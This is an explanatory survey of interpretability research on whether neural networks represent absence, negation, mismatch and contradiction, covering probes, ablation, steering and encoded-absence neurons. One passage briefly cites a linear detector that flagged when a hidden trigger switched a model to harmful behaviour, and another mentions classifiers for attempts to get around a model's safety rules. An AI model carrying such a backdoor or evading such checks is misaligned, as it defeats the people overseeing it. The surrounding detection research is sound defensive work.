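# Whether AI models represent absence, contradiction and mismatch internally

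## What it would mean for a model to represent that something is not so

Artificial neural networks turn a text or an image into long lists of numbers and compute their output from those numbers. Interpretability researchers study what the numbers represent. They often look for features, which are patterns in the network that correspond to a concept such as "dog", and they usually find a feature by checking which inputs activate it. This approach leaves open whether a network also represents the absence of a dog, a mismatch between a caption and its image, or a contradiction between two sentences. A lie detector or an error check that works from a model's internals would need some signal of this kind.

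### Seven cases on one photograph

A photograph shows a cat on a sofa and no dog. Seven situations involving this photograph have something to do with "not", and evidence that a model handles one is not evidence that it handles the others.

| Case | With the cat photograph | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The model's "dog" feature stays near zero | A feature does not respond |
| Encoded absence | A neuron is more active because no dog is there | The absence of a concept from the input raises a neuron's activation, and its presence lowers it |
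| Negation | The caption reads "no dog on the sofa" | An operation in language ("not", "no", "without") that reverses or excludes what a phrase says |
| Mismatch | The caption reads "a dog on the sofa" | Two sources disagree about the same thing |
| Contradiction | A text reads "there is a dog on the sofa and there is no dog on the sofa" | Two claims, or two parts of one claim, cannot both be true |
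| Falsehood | Someone states that a dog is on this sofa | A statement disagrees with the facts |
| Lie | The owner, who knows that only the cat is there, tells a visitor about a dog | A speaker asserts what the speaker believes to be false, in order to mislead |

An inactive feature is easy to confuse with a representation that something is absent. A "dog" feature that stays near zero on the cat photograph also stays near zero on a photograph of a bridge and on a blank grey square. Most features are inactive most of the time. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, split the internal states of the language model Gemma 3 4B into 16,384 features and found about 11 of them active on an average prompt. The inactivity of the other roughly 16,373 features does not mean that the model represents that many things as missing.

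To encode a concept's absence, a network needs some activation that is higher when the concept is missing. Suppose a neuron (a single unit of the network) receives a constant input of 1 and a negative connection from the dog feature d, so that its activation is max(0, 1 − d). On the cat photograph, d is 0 and the neuron's activation is 1; with a dog in the picture, the activation drops to 0. Later layers can then respond to the dog's absence as easily as to the cat's presence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) describe a variant in which another concept supplies the positive input, so that the neuron responds to something like "cat and no dog". Under their definition, a neuron encodes a concept's absence only if adding that concept to the network's input lowers the neuron's activation.

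Observation alone cannot replace that intervention, because a neuron that never fires on dog photographs may be a neuron for teapots. Hesse and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that labelled neurons with logical formulas containing "not", because those labels recorded only that the neuron's active regions did not overlap with the concept. Many networks also replace negative values with zero before passing them on, so a neuron that a dog has pushed down to −3 and a neuron that dogs do not affect both read 0 afterwards. They can be distinguished only by their values before that step.

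Negation and mismatch vary independently. If a photograph shows a cat and no dog, the captions "a cat" and "no dog" fit it, while "a dog" and "no cat" do not. A detector that responds only to negation would classify two of these four captions correctly as fitting or not fitting, but it would score 100% on a test that used only "a cat" and "no cat". The caption "no dog" also contains the word "dog". This matters for models with bag-of-words behaviour, which treat a caption as a set of words and ignore their order, their relations and what "not" applies to.

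A contradiction can occur in text alone, without a photograph. Lee pairs the claim that one object is, at a single moment, both "entirely red and not red" with the coherent "The object is red on one side and not red on the other". Both contain "not", so the presence of that word doesn't distinguish them. A false statement, unlike a contradiction, can be coherent, and the facts it conflicts with are often missing from the input, so the model has to supply them from its training. With a doctored photograph, the caption and image can match and both be false. When a model's own output asserts something false or unsupported by the input, such as a dog on this sofa, it is usually called a hallucination.

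Lying depends on what the speaker believes. An owner who mistakes the cat for a dog in bad light and calls it a dog says something false without lying. An owner who believes the dog is asleep under the blanket and tells a visitor that there is no dog there is lying, even if the dog left an hour ago. A detector of false statements and a detector of lies should therefore disagree about both owners.

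### Where such a signal could sit

Most of the models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image into patches, and it holds a vector for each of them at every layer. That vector is the hidden state. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives:

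new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

Attention heads move information between positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. The words in "no dog" occupy different positions, so only attention heads can combine their information, and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that they do so in early layers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states, to which many neurons contribute.

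Models that handle both images and text come in two main types, which differ in where a mismatch could be represented. An image-text matching model such as CLIP has one network for images and another for texts. Each produces a single vector, and the model scores how similar the two vectors are. Training raises the score for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. Because neither network receives the other's input, no hidden state in CLIP can represent "this caption does not fit this image"; the disagreement can appear only in the final score. The text vector can still reflect the negation in "no dog", but to match such captions correctly, the image vector would have to score well against "no dog", "no piano" and every other true statement of absence.

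A generative vision-language model is a language model that takes both image features and text tokens as input and answers in text. Its attention heads can relate the word "dog" to the image patches. Such a model could represent a mismatch between the text and the image in a distinct hidden state, but its design does not guarantee this.

### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, w·h + b, where the weights w define a direction. If the probe does well on examples outside its training set, the property is decodable. Researchers often report probe results as an AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular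 threshold, so a high value doesn't show which threshold to use in practice.

The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of a language model and applies the matrix that the model uses at the end to score possible next words. It shows which word would score highest if the computation stopped there. Middle layers may store information in a format that this matrix does not suit, so an uninformative result is weak evidence that the information is missing. Probes, the logit lens and the model's own answer are all readouts, which are procedures that turn a hidden state into a prediction.

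A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Lee's 16,384 features came from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers commonly name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly. This works better for concepts that are present in the input than for concepts that are missing from it.

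The remaining tools change the model's computation. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see how the output changes. To remove a direction v of length 1, it replaces the hidden state h with h − (h·v)v. Activation patching copies all or part of a hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another, for example from "no dog" into "a dog", to see whether the answer changes to the one the first input gave. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the hidden state while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of inputs. *Line of Sight* (2025) computes this difference for two classes of images and adds it at every image position of a generative model to test whether the caption changes to match the other class.

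### Four standards of evidence

Saying that a network "represents" something can mean different things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels: an internal state carries information, carries it in a usable form, or carries information that the system actually uses. On the most permissive level, even the silent dog feature represents the missing dog, because its value differs between pictures with dogs and pictures without. At that level a representation cannot be wrong, whereas an absence signal in a richer sense could be, for instance by firing when the dog is under the blanket. How much the possibility of error matters is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) largely agrees with Harding's earlier criteria of information and use, but treats misrepresentation as an unnecessary addition.

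Four standards cover most experiments on negation, absence and mismatch. From the weakest claim about the model to the strongest, they are sensitivity, decodability, controlled decodability and causal use, though a model that relies on a shortcut can meet all four.

Sensitivity means that the output shifts when the relevant fact changes. But almost any change to the input may shift the output, so a model can appear sensitive without responding to that fact. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) controls for this. It gave language models pairs of sentences such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ...", and kept only the cases where the model repeated the verb. Changing "is happy" to "isn't happy" rules out that verb, while changing it to "is very happy" does not. BERT-base, a small model from 2018, stopped repeating the verb in 3.6%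 of cases after "isn't" and in 25.5% after "very". BERT-large did so in 44.7% of cases after "isn't", but also in 42.9% after "very". Of the four models tested, only RoBERTa-large combined a large effect of negation (64.7%) with a clearly smaller one for "very" (26%). These models are long out of date, but the same control works for any model.

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from hidden states, but a probe can do this for negation merely by detecting the word "not". Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell from the vector of one other word in a sentence whether the sentence contained "not". The classifiers were right in 72% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. The same method detected "house" in 79% of cases, "often" in 77% and "wrote" in 81%. The vectors carried information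 about neighbouring words in general, and no more about "not" than about these other words.

If "not" appears in every example without a dog and in no example with one, a probe for "no dog" may learn to detect the word instead of the dog's absence. The remedy is to add examples of two kinds. Some should use "not" while still mentioning a dog that is present, such as "the dog is not brown". Others should imply that there is no dog without using "not", such as "the cat has the sofa to itself", which implies there is no dog on the sofa.

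Researchers also disagree about what they can conclude from a successful probe. Barez and colleagues say it can establish that a property "is encoded", whereas *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reserves "encoded" for information the model is known to use. The dispute may not matter when a probe serves only as an alarm. Barez and colleagues cite a linear detector that identified when a hidden trigger had switched a model to harmful behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a detector can be useful even if no one can explain the mechanism.

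Controlled decodability is a stricter standard, which requires the probe to work on new content with surface cues held constant or measured. Two checks are common. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced one of them, the control task, which gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the real labels and 71.2% with the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so much of its success could have come from memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the hidden states themselves may help with the random task, in which case a high control score is not due to the probe alone. A control task also wouldn't catch the "not" detector, because that probe would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

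The other check, a surface baseline, does catch it. Researchers train a classifier on the text alone, with no access to the model, and measure how well it performs. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a baseline built on single words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and on attempts to get around a model's safety rules. It was weaker on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" mislead a classifier that counts words. A probe's score is weak evidence about what the model represents unless it beats the baseline's.

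Lee grouped 85 statements into 17 families, each with a puzzling or contradictory case, three rewordings and a coherent control, and tested the probe only on families left out of its training. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) peaked at 0.79, while surface baselines using sentence length and word patterns reached at most 0.54. Lee acknowledges that the probe may have picked up something about how the controls were written, because every coherent statement in the set was also a control.

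When testing whether a model represents mismatch, the choice of examples matters as much as the choice of probe. Let i be 1 if the image shows a dog and c be 1 if the caption says it does, so that the pair mismatches when i and c differ. If the hidden state holds only i and c, separately, no straight line divides the two mismatching combinations from the two matching ones. A linear probe can then classify at most three of the four correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer can compare i and c itself and get all four right. A linear probe that gets all four right is therefore good evidence that the model has made the comparison. But if every caption in the test says there is a dog, c is always 1 and mismatch just means that the image shows no dog, so a linear probe can succeed even if the model has made no comparison.

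Causal use means that changing the internal signal changes the model's output in the predicted way. A neuron can meet the definition of encoded absence without meeting this standard, because the definition covers only what changes the neuron's activity, not whether later parts of the network depend on it. A signal can also appear to meet the standard without representing absence. For example, if researchers add a "no dog" vector while a model processes a photograph of a dog, the model may answer "no" to "Is there a dog?" only because the vector made the word "no" more likely. Researchers could test for this by asking "Is the sofa free of dogs?", since a model that represents the dog as absent should answer "yes".

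Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can also disrupt its answer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which is about switching a model from one language to another, therefore compares its steering vector with random vectors of the same size. Even a clean effect does not identify a unique direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that infinitely many vectors have the same effect, because one can add any component that does not affect the output to a steering vector.

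Ablation can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how much a model needs a piece of information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction that a probe had found, then trained a fresh probe on what was left. The fresh probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. This can happen when a state stores the same fact twice, as in h = (y, y), because deleting the first copy disables the old probe but a new one can read the second. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first copy and doesn't change if it relies on the second, so neither result shows whether the model needed y. Jiang then kept removing directions, aiming for the point where no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random deletions of the same size, even though deleting a single direction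 had made some of these representations look irrelevant.

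## Neurons that respond to the absence of a feature

Hesse and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, write their definition of encoded absence as an inequality. Let f be a neuron's activation on an input x, with C = 1 if the concept is in the input and C = 0 if it is not. The neuron encodes the concept's absence in the context x if

f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

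The definition applies to one context at a time, so a neuron may encode the absence of spaniels in photographs of setters but not in photographs of bridges. It also treats any family of input patterns with a shared effect on the neuron as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it.

### A neuron for "setter and no spaniel"

The "no dog" neuron max(0, 1 − d) combined a constant positive input with a negative connection from the dog feature. The positive input can also come from an average over the previous layer or from another concept, as in "cat and no dog". Hesse and colleagues illustrate this with two similar dog breeds, the Irish setter and the Sussex spaniel. Let s and p be the strengths of setter and spaniel features in the layer below, and suppose the neuron outputs max(0, a), where a = s − 1.5p.

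| Photograph | s | p | a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Setter beside a spaniel | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spaniel | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a spaniel to the setter photograph lowers the output from 2 to 0.5, so the neuron encodes the absence of spaniels in that context. As the third row shows, this is useful to a classifier because a spaniel looks a little like a setter and would produce an output of 0.5 without the negative connection.

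### Why the usual explanations miss it

An attribution method divides a model's output among the parts of the input. For this neuron, the shares are s and −1.5p, which are 2 and 0 for the setter photograph. The resulting map highlights the setter's snout and feet. It cannot show that the spaniel's absence affected the output, because the photograph has no spaniel pixels to highlight.

Activation maximisation, which looks for the inputs that excite a neuron most, fails for a related reason. The best input for this neuron has strong setter features and no spaniel features, but a setter detector with no connection to spaniels would produce the same picture.

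Hesse and colleagues propose a remedy for each method. The first is non-target attribution, which computes the attribution for the setter neuron on photographs of other classes. On the spaniel photograph the shares are 0.5 and −3, so the spaniel's pixels receive a large negative value. This works only if the attribution method keeps the sign, and many methods report only the size. The second remedy is to search for inputs that minimise the neuron's activation. The search has to use a rather than the output, because the output is 0 for both the spaniel and the bridge. Other researchers had already minimised activations, but as a technical variant, not to find out which features' absence a neuron encodes.

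Non-target attribution is noisy, and it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. To make it feasible on a large dataset, Hesse and colleagues first found the ten image patches that activated each neuron least, then computed attributions only for the images containing those patches. The average negative attribution was 178 for these images and 112 for random images. Because random images also score high, they acknowledge that a negative attribution does not by itself show that a neuron encodes an absence.

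### From a hand-built detector to ImageNet

The first test used a small network whose weights Hesse and colleagues set by hand to imitate a model of motion vision in flies. An approaching predator causes motion in several directions across a fly's field of view, so the fly needs to distinguish that pattern from rightward motion alone. One output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, and another averages the two. For the subtracting output, standard attribution and the most activating frames showed only rightward motion. Both remedies revealed the leftward motion that suppresses that output.

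A second small network learned its weights from 20,000 images of scattered red and blue pixels, half of which also contained one green pixel. It had to tell the two kinds apart. The output for "no green pixel" developed a positive connection from the red and blue pixels and a negative one from the green pixel, as in the setter example. Adding a green pixel lowered this output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average. Training a network this small did not always succeed, and the result comes from the best of five runs.

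The larger test used three image classifiers that had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of them, VGG19 and ResNet-50, are convolutional networks, in which a "channel" applies the same computation at every position in the image. The third, ViT-B/16, is a transformer. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before classification, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner and measured the activation again. These are the averages:

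| Model | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered activations far more than random patches did in the two convolutional networks, and somewhat more in the transformer. The effect was significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. In ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first and last of the four blocks of layers and weaker in the middle two.

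These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Hesse and colleagues selected each patch because it gave a very low activation, then tested whether it lowered the activation. Almost any neuron with negative weights should pass this test. In the convolutional networks, a channel's score is also an average over positions, so a patch that produces a very low value in its corner of the image lowers the score even if the channel's response to the rest of the image is unchanged.

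The content of the patches is more informative. Channels that were important for one class often had least activating patches from a closely related class. For instance, parts of a Leonberger, a much larger breed of dog, suppressed a channel that supported "Border Collie". This evidence is qualitative and consists of a few illustrated channels. For each one, Hesse and colleagues picked three patches by hand from a set of eight. The full sets for two of these channels contain several different concepts.

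Hesse and colleagues also tested whether suppression changes the classifier's answer. For each image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the image's border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of a Leonberger, a dog breed, is also evidence for the class "Leonberger", so most of this effect could come from what the patches add. When the patches were allowed only to lower activations, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Only this second comparison isolates the effect of suppression, which is modest. They consider the estimate conservative because they chose the patches to suppress a single channel.

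### A shortcut based on absence

Encoded absence can also hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. In a public dataset of skin lesion photographs, coloured stickers often appear next to benign lesions, and a model can learn to look for the sticker instead of examining the lesion. Hesse and colleagues made an extreme version by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A common remedy penalises the model during training when the attribution for the correct answer falls on the patch. Since only benign images had patches, this penalty affected only the "benign" output. The model could still learn that a patch lowers the "malignant" output, which amounts to treating the patch's absence as evidence of cancer. Hesse and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to both outputs.

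| Training | Patches on benign test images | Patches on malignant test images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Penalty on "benign" output | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 89% | 59% | 81% |

The figures are average accuracies over five runs. A model that had never seen a patch in training also reached 81% on images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias. However, the middle column suggests that some bias remained, because the model with the penalty on both outputs recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. The method also needs resources that a developer may lack, including the location of every patch and unbiased test images for choosing the strength of the penalty. In a vision transformer, the second penalty helped less, raising accuracy on malignant images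 with patches from 56% to 60%.

In this experiment, the model's answer depends on which of its two outputs is higher, so lowering "malignant" by 2 has the same effect on the answer as raising "benign" by 2. Whether the model uses the patch's presence or its absence therefore depends partly on which output one examines. The distinction still matters in practice, because a penalty on one output does not stop the patch from affecting the other.

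### Does every inhibited neuron count?

Under the definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if the concept itself lowers the neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues include inhibition from normalisation, where a network rescales a set of values to a fixed total. For example, the class probabilities of an image classifier always sum to 1, so anything that raises the probability of "spaniel" lowers that of "teapot" unless other classes absorb the whole change. A "teapot" output can therefore encode the absence of spaniels without any specific connection between the two.

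The definition is even weaker for directions in hidden-state space than for neurons. Hesse and colleagues define a direction v as encoding the absence of a concept if the concept's presence lowers the activation along v. But if a dog raises the activation along v, it lowers the activation along −v, so every direction that encodes the presence of dogs has an opposite that encodes their absence. Finding the second adds nothing to finding the first. The sign matters for a neuron that sets negative values to zero, since only positive values reach the next layer.

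The setter neuron measures how far the evidence for a setter outweighs the evidence for a spaniel. This differs from representing the absence of a spaniel, because the neuron outputs 0 for the bridge photograph, which has no spaniel in it. It also differs from a clean "A and not B", because the neuron subtracts instead of applying a logical rule. A large setter next to a clear spaniel (s = 4, p = 2) gives 4 − 3 = 1, while a distant setter alone (s = 0.5, p = 0) gives 0.5. The photograph with the spaniel gets the higher value, so no threshold on this neuron reliably separates photographs with spaniels from those without.

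A neuron with a constant positive input comes closer to representing absence alone, because it is active on any image without the concept. The "no green pixel" output is an intermediate case because its positive input comes from red or blue pixels. Every image in its dataset has some, so the output detects missing green there, but it would be 0 on a blank image. Researchers making a stronger claim than the definition requires would need to show that the same concept lowers the neuron's activation across many contexts, that unrelated concepts lower it less, and that later layers use the difference. The random patches and the changed answers in the ImageNet tests provide some of this evidence.

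### Logical labels without inhibition

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) had earlier labelled neurons with logical formulas, some of which contained "not". For each neuron, Mu and Andreas marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and searched for a formula that picked out the same regions. They scored each formula by dividing the area it shared with the neuron's regions by the total area that either covered. They labelled one neuron "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another, which a simpler method had labelled "bullring", responded to sports fields in general, but not football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged 88 of them to have a meaningful label, and 10 of those 88 labels had the form "A AND NOT B".

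A neuron's formula can include "NOT" even if no feature inhibits the neuron. Suppose a dataset has 300 pixels of water, 100 muddy and 200 blue, and a neuron responds only to the muddy ones. The label "water" scores 100/300, or 0.33, while "water AND NOT blue" scores the maximum of 1. Yet the neuron may detect mud and have no connection to blue. Mu and Andreas describe such neurons as detectors of more specific concepts and don't claim that blue suppresses them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also computes "AND NOT" by combining the regions that concepts occupy.

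Hesse and colleagues tested these labels in their patch experiment, on the channels whose labels from the older method included a "NOT". In VGG19, patches showing the excluded concept lowered the average activation to 2.51, against 2.53 for random patches. In ResNet-50, both kinds of patch lowered it to 0.15. The labels therefore did not predict suppression. But the test is not entirely fair to a label like "water AND NOT blue", because a blue patch in the corner does not change the colour of the water. Recolouring the water would test that label directly.

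### Suppression in language models

Hesse and colleagues studied only image classifiers, but research on language models has the same blind spot. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its causal effect. Many current language models also use activation functions that let small negative values through instead of setting them to zero, so a suppressed neuron can still send a signal.

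In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the negative values of neurons. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose values were distributed least like a bell curve, and set only their negative values to zero. Accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply in Llama and Mistral, and less in Qwen. As a control, they did the same to a much larger group of ordinary neurons in Llama, enough to worsen its text prediction by the same amount. The control left grammar largely intact but raised errors on other tasks by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the selected neurons. Negative values therefore affect how the models perform, but this does not show that they encode absence, since much of their function is to separate similar grammatical words, such as determiners and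 prepositions.

Sparse autoencoders can hide suppression because most versions do not allow a feature's activation to go below zero. *AbsTopK* (2025) removes this restriction, arguing that it splits two-sided concepts into separate features or loses one side. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another design that keeps positive and negative evidence on a single direction. However, a negative value does not necessarily represent absence. On a sentiment scale, for example, it can represent negative sentiment, which is more than a lack of positive sentiment.

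An "A and not B" feature can also be a product of the sparse autoencoder and reveal little about the model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature from the language model Gemma 2 2B that was active on words beginning with S, but not on the word "short". Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. Since "short" always begins with S, a feature for "short" can represent both the word and its first letter, and the general S feature can stay inactive. Formally, the S feature encodes the absence of "short", because changing another S word to "short" lowers its activation. But the model still represented the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model's preference for the answer "S" fell sharply, and this effect vanished once they had removed the S direction from that feature. They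 found this pattern, called feature absorption, in every autoencoder they tested.

A better candidate comes from experiments in which researchers add a concept's vector to a language model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects an injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies "gate" features that support the default answer "No". An injected concept activates other features that suppress the gate, which allows the model to report a detection. Ablating the suppressing features made the gate more active, as expected if they inhibit it. The gate's activity correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how often the model detected a concept. The same gate responds to injections of "trees" and "bread", so it is closer to a signal that nothing has been injected than to a signal that a particular concept, such as trees, is absent.

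## How language models compute "not"

In the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "amphibian" should make the answer "frog" less likely, although it usually makes "frog" more likely. To answer well, a language model has to override an association it learned from a great deal of text. Researchers can tell from the answer whether the model did so, and then look for the components responsible.

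Early models mostly failed to adjust their predictions for "not". Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave BERT sentences with the last word missing and compared the probabilities of a true and a false completion. BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every affirmative sentence, such as "A robin is a ...", but preferred the false one in every negated sentence, such as "bird" after "A robin is not a ...". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" and similar words into tens of thousands of fill-in-the-blank questions, and the models' top predictions often stayed the same. BERT-large even gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can".

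These tests partly measured which sentences people write, because BERT learns to predict likely words and hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree". On a small set of more natural negated sentences, Ettinger found that BERT-base favoured the true completion in 87.5% of cases and BERT-large in all of them. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. It memorised the training sentences but did poorly on new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn negation, but had not learned it from predicting missing words.

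### Sensitive to "not" and still wrong

Newer models respond to "not" more than their answers suggest. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tested six base models (models not trained to follow instructions) of about 7 billion parameters. The test set puts 162 questions into four formats, which makes 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt reads "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the second replaces "indeed" with "not". Each prompt has one designated answer, in this case "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second.

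Both of their main measures use logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next words. When one word's logit is 1 higher than another's, that word is about 2.7 times as probable. The following logits are invented:

| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 7 | 6 | −1 |

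This pair counts as an error for accuracy on negated prompts, because "dog" doesn't score above "frog" in the second row. It counts as a success for sensitivity, which requires only that the difference in the last column rise from the first row to the second, as it does here from −5 to −1. "Not" cuts the advantage of "frog" from about 148 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, which is a large effect but too small to change the answer.

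All six models showed this pattern. The last column gives their accuracy on negated prompts after an intervention on their later layers.

| Model | Accuracy, "indeed" | Accuracy, "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy, "not", after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
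| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because a shift of any size in the right direction counts. Zhou and colleagues checked that the average shift was larger than for randomly chosen answer words, and they found similar results when they averaged over several correct answers per prompt. However, the pairs contrast "not" with "indeed", so if "indeed" itself raises the score of "frog", some of the shift is not caused by negation. A third version of each prompt with neither word would separate the two effects.

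Intermediate versions of OLMo 2, published by its developers, suggest that the models' accuracy near 50% was not due to guessing. OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then recovered and stabilized, while its sensitivity was present from an early stage. A model that guessed would have stayed near 50% throughout, so OLMo 2 seems to have first acquired a systematic preference for answers like "frog".

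### The late-layer shortcut

Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to attention heads in the later layers. These heads appear to carry the ordinary association between "amphibian" and "frog" to the position where the model produces its answer, even when the input contains "not".

To test this, they restricted all attention heads from a chosen layer onwards, so that each position could attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker with no content. This stopped the heads from moving information between words. The ablation is mild because the models already placed 64% to 80% of the final token's attention on these two positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% when the restriction began at layer 17 of 32. By that layer, accuracy on the "indeed" prompts had almost reached its normal level. Skipping the later layers with the logit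 lens also helped, but usually less.

The reported gains are probably a little too high, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts that they used to measure accuracy. The intervention also disables every head in many layers at once, so it shows that late attention does harm but not which heads are responsible. About a third of the answers were still wrong after the intervention, so the shortcut explains only part of the failure.

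### Suppression or construction

A model could arrive at "dog" in two ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. This is plausible because earlier research found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to. Under the construction hypothesis, the model first combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation, which then raises the scores of suitable answers such as mammals. For "not a gas", the new representation would resemble "solid" or "liquid".

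Only construction requires an internal state that stands for "not Y" as a whole, and even that state may not represent an absence. If the model turns "not a gas" into "solid", it has replaced one positive concept with another. This works when a category has few alternatives, but it's less clear what would replace "no dog".

Zhou and colleagues traced the computation in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Attention heads first copy information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase. By layer 4 of Llama, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden state at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it, with almost no errors. This is weak evidence of negation on its own, since Kletz and colleagues had found that hidden states contain information about many neighbouring words.

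There is causal evidence for the next step, in which attention heads around layer 14 of Llama carry information from the negated phrase to the final position. When Zhou and colleagues patched in the output of these heads from the "indeed" prompt, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. But patching also brings in evidence for "frog", which could change the answer even if the original output had contributed nothing. They therefore repeated the test with the attention restriction, which only removes information, and accuracy dropped at the same depth. Accuracy rose when they applied the restriction around layer 17, which shows that some attention undermines negation only a few layers after the attention that supports it.

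To find out what the heads around layer 14 contribute, they applied the logit lens to the attention output. The highest-scoring words included "solid" for "not a gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". For "not in Europe", the lowest-scoring words included "Europeans". A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then labelled the words for the whole dataset. It found words related to "not Y" among the highest-scoring in over 80% of the negated prompts, and words related to Y among the lowest-scoring in over 30%. Both patterns were most frequent at layer 14, where the interventions had their largest effect.

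The feed-forward layers that follow, roughly layers 17 to 25, appear to turn this output into specific answers. Zhou and colleagues split the output of these layers into sparse autoencoder features and looked for the ones that contributed most to the correct answer. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe". They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features for only 8, so this last step has the least support.

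### Is construction really the main mechanism?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the two percentages that construction plays the larger role, but the comparison is less informative than it looks. The labelling model was given ten words from each of nine layers, and a single match among these 90 words was enough for a prompt to count. The model was instructed to look for evidence of "not Y" and leave out doubtful cases, but the instructions also included a worked example that counts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable", because what remains has not decomposed.

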